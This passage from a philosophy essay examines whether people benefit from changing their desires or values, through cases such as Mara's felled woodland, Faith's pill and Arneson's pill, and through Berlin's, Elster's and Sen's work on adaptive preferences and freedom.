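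Fehige accepts that even a perfectly satisfied life is no better for someone than never having been born, since both score 0, and that a single frustrated desire makes the life worse than never having been born. Singer tried to avoid this conclusion by treating some ordinary amount of frustration as the zero point, but he conceded that choosing such a point seems ad hoc.

Hemmerich's case of Beth, a prisoner who strongly wants to be free, shows how far the rule favours deletion. Beth can try to escape through a tunnel, and would probably succeed, or she can take a pill that is certain to remove her desire for freedom. Let the strength of her desire be 6 and her chance of escaping be *p*.

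- If only frustration counts, the tunnel is worth −6 × (1 − *p*) and the pill is worth 0. She should take the pill unless escape is certain.
- If satisfaction counts too, the tunnel is worth 6*p* − 6 × (1 − *p*) = 12*p* − 6. She should try the tunnel if her chance is better than one in two.

Hemmerich finds the antifrustrationist advice absurd, and it does seem so, since it implies that getting out would be no better for Beth than ceasing to care whether she does.

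The 6 points for deletion also assume that it is bad for a person not to get what she wants. Heathwood, in *Ill-Being for Desire Satisfactionists*, compares this "Frustration View" with an "Aversion View", on which the bad thing is getting what one is averse to. He offers a new argument for the Aversion View, although he thinks the Frustration View is more plausible than its critics suppose. On the Aversion View, if Mara merely loved the woodland, its loss deprives her of a good but does her no further harm, so she gains nothing by ceasing to love it. If she also hates the sight of the stumps, as most people in her position probably would, she gains by ceasing to hate it.

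Reactive theorists have to decide whether a desire still counts after its owner has deleted it. If it does, Mara gains nothing by ceasing to care about the woodland, because her old desire is still frustrated. But then nobody could gain by giving up a frustrated desire, and a man of fifty would still be worse off because he never drove a train, which he wanted to do when he was six.

If a deleted desire doesn't count, deletion is worth 6 points. Reactive theorists should then advise Mara to stop wanting the woodland once it has gone, but not to start wanting the hillside. Epictetus gave beginners much the same advice. But Barry was answering a complaint about abandoning loyalties, and if people gain by dropping any attachment that has turned out badly, he has answered only half of that complaint.

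### Attempts to state the reactive view

Dietz tests versions of the reactive view with a case in which a hypnotist makes a woman want a copy of *The Song of Roland*, a medieval French poem. Once she wants the book, getting it seems to benefit her, however odd the origin of the desire. A bystander who knew the hypnosis was coming and couldn't prevent it would also seem to benefit her by ordering the book in advance. Reactive theorists need to accept both claims while denying that the hypnotist benefits her by making her want a book that he then gives her.

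Antifrustrationists can do this, since the book cancels a debit. Dietz finds their view too pessimistic, and also objects that it isn't really reactive, because it implies that frustration is bad for people whether or not they care about avoiding it, just as the proactive view implies that satisfaction is good for them whether or not they want it.

Another idea is to exclude desires with the wrong kind of cause, such as hypnosis, an infomercial or a lack of alternatives. But then the woman would never benefit from the book, even after years of wanting it. And people could still benefit from any number of new satisfied desires, as long as the causes were acceptable.

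Another version judges every possible course of events by the desires the person actually has. Suppose the hypnotist makes the woman want the book and buys it for her. If he had bought it without hypnotising her, she would still have had the book she actually wants, so by this standard she would have been just as well off, and the hypnosis gained her nothing. But this also implies that, without the hypnosis, she would have benefited from a book she didn't want. Eden Lin points out that on this view someone could count as well off in a life where every desire she had was frustrated. Dietz adds that, before he acts, the hypnotist can still truly say that she will benefit if he creates the desire and won't if he doesn't.

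Excluding *future* desires is simpler. The woman's desire doesn't count before the hypnosis, but it does once she has it. On this view, though, saving for old age would do a young woman no good if she doesn't yet care about her old age, and the bystander who orders the book early would do nothing for its future owner. How well someone's whole life goes would also depend on the day one asked, even if every fact about that life stayed the same.

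Some desire theorists count only the desires that a person would want to have after careful, informed reflection. If her present self does the reflecting, this view has the same problems as excluding future desires. If her future selves reflect too, the hypnotised woman may be happy to go on loving medieval poetry, in which case the new desire counts.

Dietz's most promising version ignores a desire only from the perspective of someone whose present choice determines whether it will exist. While the hypnotist is deciding what to do, the desire doesn't count from his perspective, but it counts from the bystander's, and tomorrow it will count from the hypnotist's too. This gives the right answers about the book, but it makes a person's wellbeing depend on whose perspective is taken and when. The bystander should regard the hypnosis as a benefit to the woman, and so should the woman herself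 if she has no say in the matter, but the hypnotist would be right to deny that he was benefiting her.

On this version, Mara's love of open ground doesn't count while she is deciding whether to acquire that love, but it counts fully once she has it. Many people would say something similar about her. But this version gives no single answer to how well off she would be.

### Faith's choice

Dale Dorsey tries to keep what is attractive about the reactive view by applying it to *prudential reasons*, or reasons of self-interest, rather than building it into a theory of wellbeing. His example is Faith, an admired Air Force pilot who has long wanted to be an astronaut and has one last set of tests to take. She could instead take a pill that permanently replaces this desire with an equally strong one to be an Air Force pilot, which she already is. *Hidden Desires* stipulates that she would pass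 the tests. The simple theory then counts the two options as equally good for her, although nearly everyone would tell her to take the tests.

Dorsey agrees that the new desire would raise her "welfare score", or how well off she is overall. But he holds that she has prudential reason to do only what promotes the things she wants independently of this choice. On his view, she therefore has a reason to take the tests and none to take the pill, even if the pill would leave her with the higher score.

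Dorsey claims that self-interest can require someone to do what leaves her worse off, but Dietz finds it hard to see how. Dorsey's example, adapted from a case by Richard Arneson, is a pill that makes a man content with a much easier ambition. Dorsey calls this a terrible tragedy but denies that it makes the man worse off. Dietz replies that if it is a tragedy for the man, it presumably does make him worse off.

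*Hidden Desires* adds cases in which people seem to have prudential reason to change what they want. Someone who prefers Japanese food may have reason to try Burmese food if she would come to love it much more. A would-be violinist with no musical talent may have reason to become interested in engineering, for which he has a gift. A man who badly wants to be taller would do better to want the height he has. He is like Mara after the felling, since neither can satisfy the old desire. Faith is more like Mara before the felling, when Mara could still have got what she wanted.

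The paper's own explanation is that Faith has desires the story leaves out. People usually want to keep the ambitions that make them who they are, to avoid changing their minds by artificial means, and to lead meaningful lives. Suppose her desire to be an astronaut has a strength of 5 and her desire to keep that ambition has a strength of 3. Becoming an astronaut satisfies both desires and scores 5 + 3 = 8. Taking the pill satisfies a new desire of strength 5 but frustrates her desire to keep her ambition, so it scores 5 - 3 = 2.

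The pill could also give Faith a desire to be rid of her old ambition. If that desire had a strength of 3, the pill would score 5 and she should still refuse it. At a strength of 6, the options would tie at 8. *Hidden Desires* accepts that self-interest would then be neutral, although Faith might have other reasons to take the tests, such as self-respect. By the same arithmetic, a strength of 7 would make the pill the better choice. So hidden desires explain why people recoil from ordinary cases, but they make refusal better for Faith only when the desires the pill creates are weak enough.

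### When a satisfied desire benefits someone

Whether a deleted desire still counts depends partly on when people benefit from getting what they want. In *Desire Satisfaction and Temporal Well-Being*, Choo (2025) compares the possible answers using two people whose desire and its object never exist at the same time.

Helen sang karaoke at university without caring how well she sang. At fifty she takes up singing seriously and comes to want to have sung well back then. She did sing well, though she doesn't know it. Gary, at twenty-one, wants to live in Japan. He loses interest in his late twenties, and at thirty his employer posts him there.

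| When does the benefit occur? | Helen | Gary |
|---|---|---|
| When the person has the desire | At fifty | At twenty-one |
| When the object is the case | At university | At thirty |
| At whichever time is later | At fifty | At thirty |
| At both times taken as a single whole | University and fifty together | Twenty-one and thirty together |
| Only when desire and object coincide | Never | Never |
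| Choo's view | At fifty | Never |

Choo thinks it natural to say that Helen benefits at fifty and Gary doesn't benefit at all, though he admits that not everyone he asked agreed with both judgments. He also defends two principles. The first is that a person can benefit from a satisfied desire only while she has the desire, since otherwise something could be good for her when she doesn't care about it. The second is that she can't benefit until every condition for the benefit has been met, just as nobody has tenure until the university approves the application. Together they leave no time at which Gary could benefit, but allow Helen to benefit at fifty.

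If Gary gains nothing from getting what he no longer wants, he also seems to lose nothing by not getting it. This is a reason to think that a deleted desire stops counting, and therefore that Mara can benefit from letting the woodland go.

Choo argues that Helen is better off in a world where she forms the wish to have sung well than in one where she doesn't, even if she sang equally well in both. This is the proactive view, which a reactive theorist would reject. If Choo is right, people could benefit again and again by forming desires that past events already satisfy. Mara, for example, could come to care that the woodland stood for four hundred years, a fact about the past that logging can't change.

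*Concurrentism*, the view that people benefit only when desire and object coincide, would rule out such benefits from the past. Satisfying Mara's desire for open ground can still benefit her, because she has the desire while the ground is open. The difficulty is deciding how *much* she benefits. In the simplest version of concurrentism, this depends on how strong the desire is when its object comes about. Mariqueo-Russell objects that a driver in a rage may want to shout at another motorist more strongly than a writer, after years of work, wants to finish her book. Shouting would then benefit the driver more than finishing the book benefits the writer. If the writer's enthusiasm also dipped in the last minute, she would lose much of the benefit.

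One response is that the driver's desire only *feels* strong. People can want something strongly and feel very little. Most employees, for example, strongly want to keep their jobs but feel very little about it. Mariqueo-Russell accepts that a desire's strength can differ from how strong it feels, but thinks this only makes the problem rarer, since the real strength of desires also varies.

Heathwood once suggested treating a desire as a series of momentary desires, each with its own strength. If each moment lasts a second, someone who wants to play a ninety-minute football match has 5,400 satisfied desires, while a climber who wants to reach the summit of Everest has one. Counting this way would also make it beneficial to want things that simply continue to be the case, since Mara's desire for the open hillside would add another satisfied desire every second of the day.

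Mariqueo-Russell proposes multiplying a desire's average strength by a measure of how long the person has had it, with each extra year adding less than the one before. If the measure were, for example, the square root of the number of years, and Mara had wanted the woodland for 25 years at an average strength of 6, saving it would be worth 6 × 5 = 30. Satisfying an equally strong desire for open ground would be worth 6 × 1 = 6 after one year, and would reach 30 only after 25 years. This weighting would explain why people are reluctant to trade an old attachment for a new one, while still giving the new one some value.

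The proposal also has odd results. It implies that if you want to go for a run at some point today, you benefit more by putting it off until the evening, and that a desire that triples in strength before it is satisfied counts no more than one that shrinks to a third, if both last equally long and have the same average strength. Mariqueo-Russell replies that satisfying a growing desire usually *feels* better, and that people want to feel good, so satisfying the desire to feel good makes up the difference.

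### Desires that are satisfied from the start

Hemmerich calls a desire *trivially satisfied* if it is already satisfied when the person forms it. For example, on her eightieth birthday, Gertrude forms a desire to live past seventy. She wants this for its own sake, and it is a sensible thing to want. She then forms desires to live past sixty-five, sixty and fifty-five. If each desire has a strength of 2, the four together add 8 points to her total of satisfaction minus frustration, and she could add more by forming more desires of this kind.

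Gertrude might be *grateful* to have lived so long, which could well be good for her. But Hemmerich asks us to imagine that she has the desires without gratitude, gladness or conscious appreciation, and it is then hard to believe that they improve her life. If they did, someone with no interest in mathematics would also be better off for acquiring a desire that 396 + 575 equal 971.

Hemmerich argues that people can want what they already have, though one might object that nobody can. As a schoolchild, Hemmerich heard about Euler's identity, a famously elegant equation, and wanted it to be true. Hemmerich still wanted this after learning of the proofs. People likewise want their friends to like them even when they know their friends do.

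Heathwood's test of genuine attraction rules out some examples, such as a desire not to be eaten by a dinosaur, because most people find nothing positively appealing about not being eaten by one. It doesn't rule out the example of Euler's identity, which does appeal to people who admire it. Counting only desires about one's own life doesn't help either, because Gertrude's desires are about her own life.

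If desire theorists declared that trivially satisfied desires don't count, tiny differences in timing would matter too much. Suppose that one second before her fiftieth birthday, Dorothy forms a strong desire to live past fifty. Her desire would count, but it would not if she formed it a second later.

They could also exclude desires that are almost certain to come true without anyone trying to satisfy them. Hemmerich's counterexample is Eve, who badly wants to see her friend Florence. Under this exclusion, seeing Florence is good for Eve if the two arrange to have coffee, but not if they happen to be in the same train carriage and are bound to meet on the platform. A broader exclusion, covering every desire that is almost certain to come true, would imply that nobody benefits from a favourite lunch that is sure to arrive.

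If Mara forms her desire for open ground after the felling, it is trivially satisfied. If she had formed it the evening before, with the chainsaws already on the hill, it would not have been trivially satisfied. One night, like the one second in Dorothy's case, seems too small a difference to decide whether she benefits.

### Acquiring a new interest

Proactive theorists can point to more familiar cases than pills and hypnosis. People introduce a friend to rock climbing or a new dish and think they are doing her a favour. The friend who takes up climbing had no desire to climb before, and now she has one that she satisfies every weekend.

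The example is less clear than it seems, because climbing also gives her pleasure, which a hedonist would count as a benefit by itself. A reactive theorist can add that she already wanted to enjoy herself and spend time with her friends, so climbing satisfies desires she had all along. The same explanation fits many ordinary cases, such as learning to like broccoli.

Other cases are harder for the reactive view. A newborn baby has hardly any desires about her future, yet she seems to lose a great deal if she dies, mostly the satisfaction of desires she would have formed later. On the reactive view, her death is bad for her only insofar as it frustrates what she already wants, which may be little more than milk and warmth. Dietz thinks the proactive view explains her loss better.

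Hemmerich's example of Anna makes a similar point about adults. Severe depression has taken away all her desires except a desire to lie in bed all day, and she does. Antifrustrationists must say that she could not be better off. Reactive theorists needn't go that far, but they can't say that she would benefit from caring about something again, since she has no frustrated desire for that to satisfy. Anyone treating her would surely think otherwise. (She would presumably also feel better, so hedonists can explain this case too.)

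Dietz also asks what reactive theorists should say about giving someone a new *frustrated* desire. If a hypnotist made the woman long for a book that no longer exists, he would seem to harm her, which makes it awkward to deny that a new satisfied desire can benefit her. Defenders of the population slogan that Barry adapted face the same difficulty if they also think it wrong to create miserable people.

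These cases suggest that some new satisfied desires benefit people, while Gertrude's birthday suggests that others don't. In *The Desire Machine*, Forrester tries to distinguish the two kinds by claiming that desires, like fears and beliefs, can be *fitting* or unfitting. A fear is fitting if its object could harm you, and a desire is fitting if its object is desirable. On his view, the more fitting a satisfied desire is, the more it adds to wellbeing. People who leave his machine approving of every injustice therefore gain little, however many of their desires are satisfied.

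What is desirable can vary from one individual to another. Dog food, for example, is desirable for Forrester's dog but not for Forrester. But he admits he has given up the idea that a person's own desires determine what is good for her. He has moved towards an objective list theory, and he would need to explain what makes things desirable before anyone could use his view to advise Mara.

Mara's new desire could resemble either Gertrude's or the climber's. If she acquires a bare preference for open ground and goes about her day as before, she seems to have gained nothing. But if she starts going up the hill to watch the skylarks, learns the names of the heathland flowers and looks forward to the view, she has a new interest like any other. That the timber company made it possible is no reason to deny that it is good for her.

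Dietz doesn't claim to have refuted the reactive view, but he thinks every version of it has drawbacks. He adds that even if new satisfied desires do benefit people, someone may have reasons apart from her wellbeing to keep the desires she has, such as being true to herself. But he thinks a large enough gain in wellbeing can outweigh these reasons, and that a proactive theorist will then have to concede that the person ought to change what she wants.

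## Attachment, autonomy and reasons for valuing

If someone ought to change what she wants whenever the gain in wellbeing is large enough, she may have to stop loving the people and things she now loves. Rawls thought that people who were ready to do this would have no character of their own.

### Bare persons

In *Social unity and primary goods*, Rawls adapts the formula *w* = *u*(*x*, *y*) from the economist Kenneth Arrow. A person's overall satisfaction, *w*, is determined by her circumstances, *x*, such as her property, rights and opportunities, and by features of the person herself, *y*, such as her talents, desires and ultimate aims. Rawls imagines a society whose members all accept one ranking of every combination of *x* and *y*, and all try to move up it. They would be as willing to change their desires as to improve their circumstances. For Mara, learning to love a bare hillside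 would be the same sort of step as finding a better job.

Rawls calls such people "bare persons" and thinks they make psychological sense only on a hedonist picture, in which everyone seeks agreeable feeling, whatever its source. Real people judge lives by their own commitments. Some love contemplating nature and looking after it, while others love risk and rivalry, and each group may find the other's way of life distasteful. Mara is presumably one of the nature lovers, and she would hardly be interested to hear that she would be more satisfied as a rally driver.

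As an objection to value-adjustment, the argument runs as follows:

1. Being attached to something involves wanting to stay attached to it.
2. Someone who would change any value for the sake of more satisfaction does not want to stay attached to anything in particular.
3. So she has no real attachments.
4. A life without attachments lacks much of what makes a life worth having.

What Voorhoeve observes about friendship supports the first premise, and he thinks the same holds for causes such as ending world poverty.

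The second premise, however, concerns a standing readiness to change one's values, and people can adjust a value without having that readiness. A widower can remarry without having been ready to replace his first wife while she was alive. Mara could fight for the woodland and give up her attachment to it only once the trees are down. A theory of wellbeing also need not imply that people should pursue their own wellbeing above everything else. The objection therefore applies to a policy of adjusting one's values whenever doing so is beneficial, but not to every adjustment.

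Such a policy would also partly defeat itself, because values are stable by definition. If Mara would drop the open hillside next month for something easier to satisfy, she has acquired a whim rather than a value. A bare person could therefore satisfy few values, however many desires they satisfied.

### Arneson's pill

The philosopher Richard Arneson imagines a pill that would change his desires abruptly, though no loss has prompted the change. He is married to Sam, committed to his family and friends, and dedicated to philosophy and mountain biking. The pill would wipe out these desires and leave him wanting only casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television. These wants are so easy to satisfy that he would be more satisfied over his lifetime.

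Arneson writes that if a friend swallowed such a pill by mistake, we should on balance be "neither glad nor sad, for the friend's sake". St. Jules argues in *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* that the pill can leave the person who takes it worse off.

He first changes the example so that contempt for television can't explain our reaction. The pill now makes Arneson want only to learn about the world. Arneson leaves Sam, his friends and his career, lives modestly and reads science all day with great pleasure. He has no false beliefs about his situation. His life would have been happy without the pill, but it is happier with it, even after we subtract the frustration of his former desires. Given this last stipulation, a hidden desire to keep his old ambitions can't outweigh the gain, as it did for Faith, the pilot who could take a pill instead of becoming an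 astronaut.

If Arneson cares more about being satisfied than about Sam, St. Jules doesn't object, since it is Arneson's life. But suppose he cares more about Sam and would rather not take the pill. St. Jules argues:

1. What is better for someone has to match the way he himself cares about things.
2. By the attitudes Arneson has, and would keep if left alone, the pill makes things worse.
3. The attitudes that favour the pill will exist only if he takes it, so refusing it neglects nothing that he cares about or ever will.
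4. Therefore the pill is worse for him, however satisfied it would make him.

St. Jules connects this with the "Platinum Rule" of treating others as they would have us treat them. We follow the rule throughout Arneson's life if we leave him alone, but we break it at the moment we force the pill on him, whatever he says afterwards. This is a form of the reactive view, applied to all of a person's attitudes.

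St. Jules considers five replies:

- **People can be wrong about what is good for them.** They may be misinformed, give too little weight to how they will feel later, or ignore some of what they feel now. St. Jules agrees that someone else may then know better. But in all these cases the person overlooks attitudes that she has or is going to have, whereas Arneson won't have the new attitudes unless he takes the pill.
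- **Morality forbids drugging people against their will, even for their benefit.** St. Jules answers that a rule about what I may do gives me no reason to stop somebody else from doing it. And if the pill really were better for Arneson, it would be unclear what the rule was protecting.
- **In practice, overriding people's consent does harm and destroys trust.** He accepts this, but thinks the pill would be bad for Arneson even if it had no such effects.
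- **The old and new attitudes are too different to compare.** Then we would have no reason to want the pill or to prevent it, which fits Arneson's verdict about his friend. St. Jules thinks we do have a reason to prevent it.
- **The case is too far-fetched to matter.** He thinks it reasonably likely that people will one day be able to reprogram conscious artificial minds in this way. In any case, an imaginary example can show that a theory of wellbeing is wrong.

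The argument rests mostly on the answer to the first reply, which does explain why Arneson shouldn't be moved by the prospect of thanking us later. But that answer favors whichever attitudes happen to come first. Suppose he swallowed the pill by accident years ago and now lives for his books. If we forced an antidote on him, we would be overriding the attitudes he has for the sake of attitudes he would otherwise never have again. St. Jules points out that Arneson, once restored, might judge that taking the pill had been a mistake. While on the pill, though, he would have called taking the antidote a mistake.

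Children also pose a problem for the argument. A girl whose parents make her practise the piano may come to love music, which she would never have done if they had let her stop. Her later love depends on their decision, so on St. Jules's reasoning it shouldn't count as a reason for the lessons. Yet many people would say that her parents did her a great favour. St. Jules could point to desires she already had, such as a desire to enjoy herself, but a pill that made Arneson happy would satisfy that desire too.

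A compromise would allow new attitudes to outweigh old ones only when the gain was large enough. It could approve of the piano lessons but forbid the pill if it made Arneson only slightly happier. St. Jules rejects this because it would still impose on people a standard that isn't theirs. His own view gives no weight to creating satisfied attitudes for their own sake, so it also gives no reason of that kind to create happy people. He expects preventing human extinction to be a lower priority on such views.

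Neither the idea of bare persons nor the pill example is a direct argument against wireheading. If a drug only gave Arneson pleasure, he would still love Sam. He might betray Sam by spending his evenings on the drug instead, but he would be neglecting someone who still mattered to him. Rawls's complaint applies to people who would accept *any* source of pleasure as a substitute for those they love, and most of them would already be hedonists before wireheading.

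### Who receives the benefit

Arneson without his marriage, friends, philosophy and bicycle may seem to be somebody else, which suggests a second objection. Value-adjustment is supposed to benefit the person whose values were unsatisfied, and it can do so only if she still exists afterwards. If a large enough change of values replaces her with a different person, or makes it unclear whether she has survived, it is unclear whether the change has benefited her.

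In a reply to a commenter, St. Jules says that identity is vague and a matter of degree, and that it depends on how many memories and other dispositions a person inherits from their past self. On this view, there is no exact point at which Mara becomes a different person, but a benefit to her later self might count for less the less that self resembles her current one.

Suppose, for illustration, that Mara survives the change to degree *d*, from 0 to 1, and that her later self's gains count for her in proportion to *d*. If adjusting her values scores 9 by her new values, it is worth 9*d* to her.

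- Before the felling, campaigning is worth 6. Adjusting is better only if *d* is more than ⅔.
- After the felling, keeping her values is worth 3, because her brother is well. Adjusting is better if *d* is more than ⅓.

If only values mattered to identity, Mara would keep the 3 points for her brother out of the original 10, so *d* would be 0.3 and she shouldn't adjust in either case. But she also keeps her memories, skills and sense of humour. If these made up half of who she is, *d* would be 0.5 + 0.15 = 0.65, and she should adjust after the felling but not before. Nobody knows how to measure *d*, and the result is sensitive to it.

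Ordinary life suggests that people can survive large changes in their values. A woman of forty may share almost none of the values she had at six, but she is still the person whose education her parents saved for. When people go through religious conversions, their friends say that they have changed, not that they have died. However, a child's values change gradually, so that each year's version of her has much in common with the last, while the pill works all at once. It is hard to see why speed should matter so much if the end result is the same, unless identity depends on a chain of small changes.

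The objection is therefore weak against Mara and stronger against an agent that rewrites *all* its values. Even then, its strength depends on what makes someone the same agent over time. The agent survives the change if having the same body or memories is enough, but not if it is essentially the pursuer of certain goals. In that case, the change ends the agent rather than merely failing to benefit it. St. Jules regards killing a person and replacing her with a happier one as a more extreme form of the same manipulation.

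Wireheading largely escapes this objection because the wirehead keeps her values and memories. It would apply only if years of bliss wore those away.

### The inner citadel

Isaiah Berlin's complaint is about freedom. In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, he describes a man who can't get what he wants and decides to want only what he is sure of getting. A tyrant may threaten to take his property, imprison him, or exile or kill the people he loves. If he no longer cares about any of these, the tyrant has no hold over him. Berlin calls this a retreat to an "inner citadel" and compares it to curing a wounded leg by cutting it off and training oneself to want nothing that requires a leg.

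He grants that such self-denial may bring integrity, serenity and spiritual strength. What he denies is that it makes anyone freer:

1. If being free meant being able to do what one wishes, people could become free just by extinguishing their wishes.
2. A tyrant could then liberate his subjects by conditioning them to want the life he had planned for them.
3. But such subjects are the opposite of free.
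4. So freedom depends on what people are able to do, and giving up a desire does not enlarge it.

Berlin compares giving up desires to avoid being hurt with locking oneself in a house to escape an enemy. The person inside may be freer than if the enemy had captured him, but he isn't freer than if he had beaten the enemy, and if he keeps retreating, he will suffocate. Berlin concludes that only death completely protects a person from being hurt through his desires.

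Berlin also observes that the ideal tends to flourish in bad times, as in Greece under Macedonian rule, Rome after the fall of the Republic, and Germany after the Thirty Years War. This suggests that the Stoics were making the best of a loss of liberty rather than discovering a better kind. They could still be right, since people with few options may be wise to want less.

Elster replies that Berlin fails to distinguish manipulation from character planning. Conditioning people to lose their desires is manipulation, and nobody should call the result freedom. In character planning, a person shapes her own wants, and if she succeeds, she can act on all of them. Elster thinks it more reasonable to call this freedom, as the Stoics and Spinoza did. He defines being free as being free to do everything that one *autonomously* wants to do.

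The definition needs an account of which wants are autonomous, and Elster admits that he has none. As a practical substitute, he proposes that, other things being equal, a person's freedom depends on the number and importance of the things that she wants to do, is free to do, and is free *not* to do. This brings him much closer to Berlin than he intended. If a prisoner deliberately trains himself to want to stay in his cell, he is free to stay but not free to leave, so by this measure his new want adds nothing to his freedom.

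Berlin and Elster can both be largely right if liberty and autonomy are different things. Liberty depends on which options are open to a person, so a prisoner cannot gain it by changing his desires. He may still be autonomous, because he can govern himself well even in a cell. Voorhoeve describes acting on one's own values and aims as a kind of agency in its own right. A person who never acted this way might still have a life with some unity of purpose, but she would not have created that unity herself.

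Changing one's own values is an exercise of autonomy if the person is guided by something she cares about. Mara might decide that bitterness is making her a poor sister and try to become less attached to the woodland. This would be her own decision, and because she makes it openly, it involves no covert influence. But if she always came to want whatever the timber company left standing, the company would determine her values, even if she made each adjustment herself.

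Adjustment by other people is a different case again. Berlin, following Kant, regards shaping people against their will as a denial of what makes them human, even when it is for their own good. He also warns against telling them that they have really consented. He calls it a "monstrous impersonation" to equate what someone *would* choose if he were a different person with what he does choose. The phrase fairly describes forcing the pill on Arneson and then citing the approval of the man it produces.

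Wireheading doesn't make a prisoner any freer either. He still wants to get out, so he would use an unlocked door if he were not too contented to get up. But he is less secure than the man in the citadel, because he depends on his supply of current, as B-19 seems to have done. A tyrant who controlled the current could get much more out of him than out of a Stoic.

### Reasons to have a value and reasons to value something

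Mara loved the woodland because it was ancient, beautiful and full of birds. Suppose she now asks why she should love the bare hillside, and someone answers, "Because then you would have what you want." That answer doesn't describe anything about the hillside, and it would be an equally good reason to love a car park.

The point can be set out in four steps:

1. To value something for its own sake is partly to see it as worth having or protecting.
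2. Only facts about the thing can show that it is worth having or protecting.
3. That the value would be satisfied is an advantage of holding the value. It does nothing to show that the thing is worth having or protecting.
4. So it gives Mara a reason to *want to value* the hillside, but no reason to value it.

Beliefs work the same way. If someone offered you a million pounds to believe that Paris is in Spain, the money would give you an excellent reason to want that belief but no evidence that it was true. Philosophers call the money a *state-given* reason because it favours being in a certain state of mind. They call evidence an *object-given* reason because it bears on what the belief is about. The marbles you could get by coming to want exactly five were also a state-given reason.

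This helps to explain why people can't change their values at will. Mara can't come to love stumps by thinking about how satisfied she would be, just as you couldn't come to believe that Paris is in Spain by thinking about the money. She has to do it indirectly. She might take a pill, if there were one, or walk up the hill every morning and look for something to like. If she notices the skylarks and the heather, she has found object-given reasons, and she can come to love the skylarks themselves even though she first went up the hill because she wanted to be satisfied.

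That is also the best answer to the objection. Someone who acquires a value for a bad reason can later hold it for a different one. For example, someone may join a choir to meet people and end up devoted to Bach. So the argument leaves open that Mara can properly value the hillside, as long as there is something about it to value. The argument is a stronger objection to Zinke's preference adjustment machine, which creates wants whether or not their objects are worth wanting.

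Subjectivists reject the second premise. They hold that things are worth having because people want them, and that a basic desire isn't a response to any worth the thing already has. If they are right, Mara's love of a car park would be no more mistaken than her love of the woodland. The only remaining objection would be that values are hard to change, and a good enough pill would remove that difficulty.

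A subjectivist can recover part of the objection by appealing to Mara's other attitudes. She has always liked birdsong, so by her own standards she has more reason to value a hillside with skylarks than a car park. But this works only while most of her values stay the same. An agent that replaces all its attitudes at once has none left by which its new values could count as poor, so subjectivism provides the weakest grounds for objecting to the most extreme change.

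This is awkward for desire theorists who don't want philosophers telling people what is good for them. If they say that some desires lack supporting reasons, they need a standard of worth that doesn't come from desire, as Forrester did when he required desires to be fitting.

Wireheading doesn't raise the same problem. Pleasure feels good, and that fact about pleasure is an object-given reason to want it. The wirehead doesn't have to find anything to admire in a bare hillside, and she can still think, correctly, that the woodland was worth saving.

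### What happens to other people

Suppose the timber company also cheated a tenant farmer out of his land, and Mara minds this deeply. If she stops minding, she no longer has an unsatisfied value, but the farmer still has no land, and he has lost an ally. The same goes for Berlin's man in the citadel. He has killed his affections so that the tyrant can't blackmail him by threatening to exile or kill the people he loved, but the tyrant may still exile or kill them.

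St. Jules mentions several ways to deal with the effects of Arneson's pill on other people. One could consider those effects separately, assume that the pill-taker's gains exceed other people's losses, or give Sam and the friends pills too, so that they no longer miss him. The last option might be acceptable for a broken marriage if everyone agreed to it. In the farmer's case, it would only add contentment to the theft, and contentment under oppression needs separate discussion.

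A defender of value-adjustment can fairly answer that this is an objection to Mara's conduct, not to the claim that she is better off. As with any selfish choice, what is good for her may be bad for others. There are also more injustices than anyone can care about, and worrying about those one can't affect helps nobody. Mara might do more for the farmer if she cared a little less about everything else. A Stoic would add that she can treat him justly without being miserable about him.

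Still, people are poor judges of what they can't affect, particularly when they would have to act together. Suppose a campaign for the farmer needs 200 of the village's 1,000 inhabitants. Any one person is unlikely to decide the outcome, so each might reasonably conclude that caring is pointless. If 900 of them stop caring for that reason, only 100 remain and the campaign fails.

Wireheading can harm the farmer too, since a blissful Mara may never get round to helping him. But she still wants him to have his land back, so he can appeal to that desire when he asks for her help. If she has adjusted her values, he must first persuade her to care whether he gets it back.

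## Adaptation to poverty and oppression, and minds designed to be content

Mara can stop caring about the farmer's land, and so can the farmer himself. If he comes to want no more than a labourer's wage and a rented room, he will no longer ask for his land back. A government that judged its policies by whether people had what they wanted would then see nothing to correct.

In the collection that Sen and Williams edited, Elster raised this problem for every form of utilitarianism. Suppose a government hands out grapes according to what people want. The fox thinks the grapes are sour, so by this measure he loses nothing by being left out. But he thinks they are sour only because he was convinced that he wouldn't get any, so his preference can't justify excluding him.

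Measuring people's money, rights and opportunities instead, as Rawls does, doesn't entirely avoid the problem. Elster points out that if one person has more money and another has more freedom, Rawls needs preferences to decide who has the better share, and those preferences may have adapted too.

### Happier before the factories

Elster's main example is whether the Industrial Revolution was good for the British. Historians compare wages, illness and deaths, but if the question is about welfare, they should also ask how people's wants changed. These invented scores for total satisfaction fit his assumptions:

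| | Village life | Early industry | Industry with wider benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the villagers' wants | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| By the factory workers' wants | 2 | 7 | 9 |

The villagers have the life they like best and score 10. Industry gives people new wants, and they score 7 because they would now like the wider prosperity in the last column. They are less satisfied than the villagers were, but they would be miserable if they had to go back to village life.

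If the scores only rank the options, a utilitarian can't recommend either one, since the villagers prefer village life and the workers prefer industry. If the scores measure amounts, 10 is more than 7, so the country should have stayed as it was. Elster finds this unacceptable. He argues that a large gain in autonomy can outweigh a small loss of satisfaction. Otherwise, a government could solve social problems by handing out tranquillisers.

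Elster argues that the workers' wants had not simply adapted to factory life, because what they wanted most was still out of reach. That is a weak sign of autonomy, since advertising can also make people want what they can't have. Elster himself accepts that the pursuit of material goods eventually becomes an addiction, though he thinks this does not happen in the early stages of industry.

A utilitarian could also blame the workers' dissatisfaction on false hopes. Elster suggests that where hardly anyone rises in society, people think they have no chance of rising, and that once some do rise, people become almost certain that they will too. Without these hopes, the workers might have been more satisfied than the villagers. Elster replies that even a realistic, modest chance of getting ahead can make people acutely dissatisfied, but he admits that his argument has a gap here.

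### Measuring what people can do and be

The economist Amartya Sen concludes that satisfaction is the wrong thing to measure. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* quotes his remark that someone who is ill, underfed and without shelter can still rank high in happiness or satisfied desires if he has learned "to take pleasure in small mercies".

Sen's best-known case is a health survey in Bengal in 1944, the year after a famine. Nearly half the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, but hardly any of the widows did, although widows were an especially deprived group. Martha Nussbaum describes Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala for decades. The kiln paid women less and kept the better jobs for men. Jayamma didn't protest, because she thought this was just how things were.

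Sen and Nussbaum would instead look at people's *capabilities*, their real opportunities to do and be things, such as being well nourished, reading or taking part in politics. A starving person lacks the capability to be well nourished, however little she minds, whereas someone who fasts has it and chooses not to use it.

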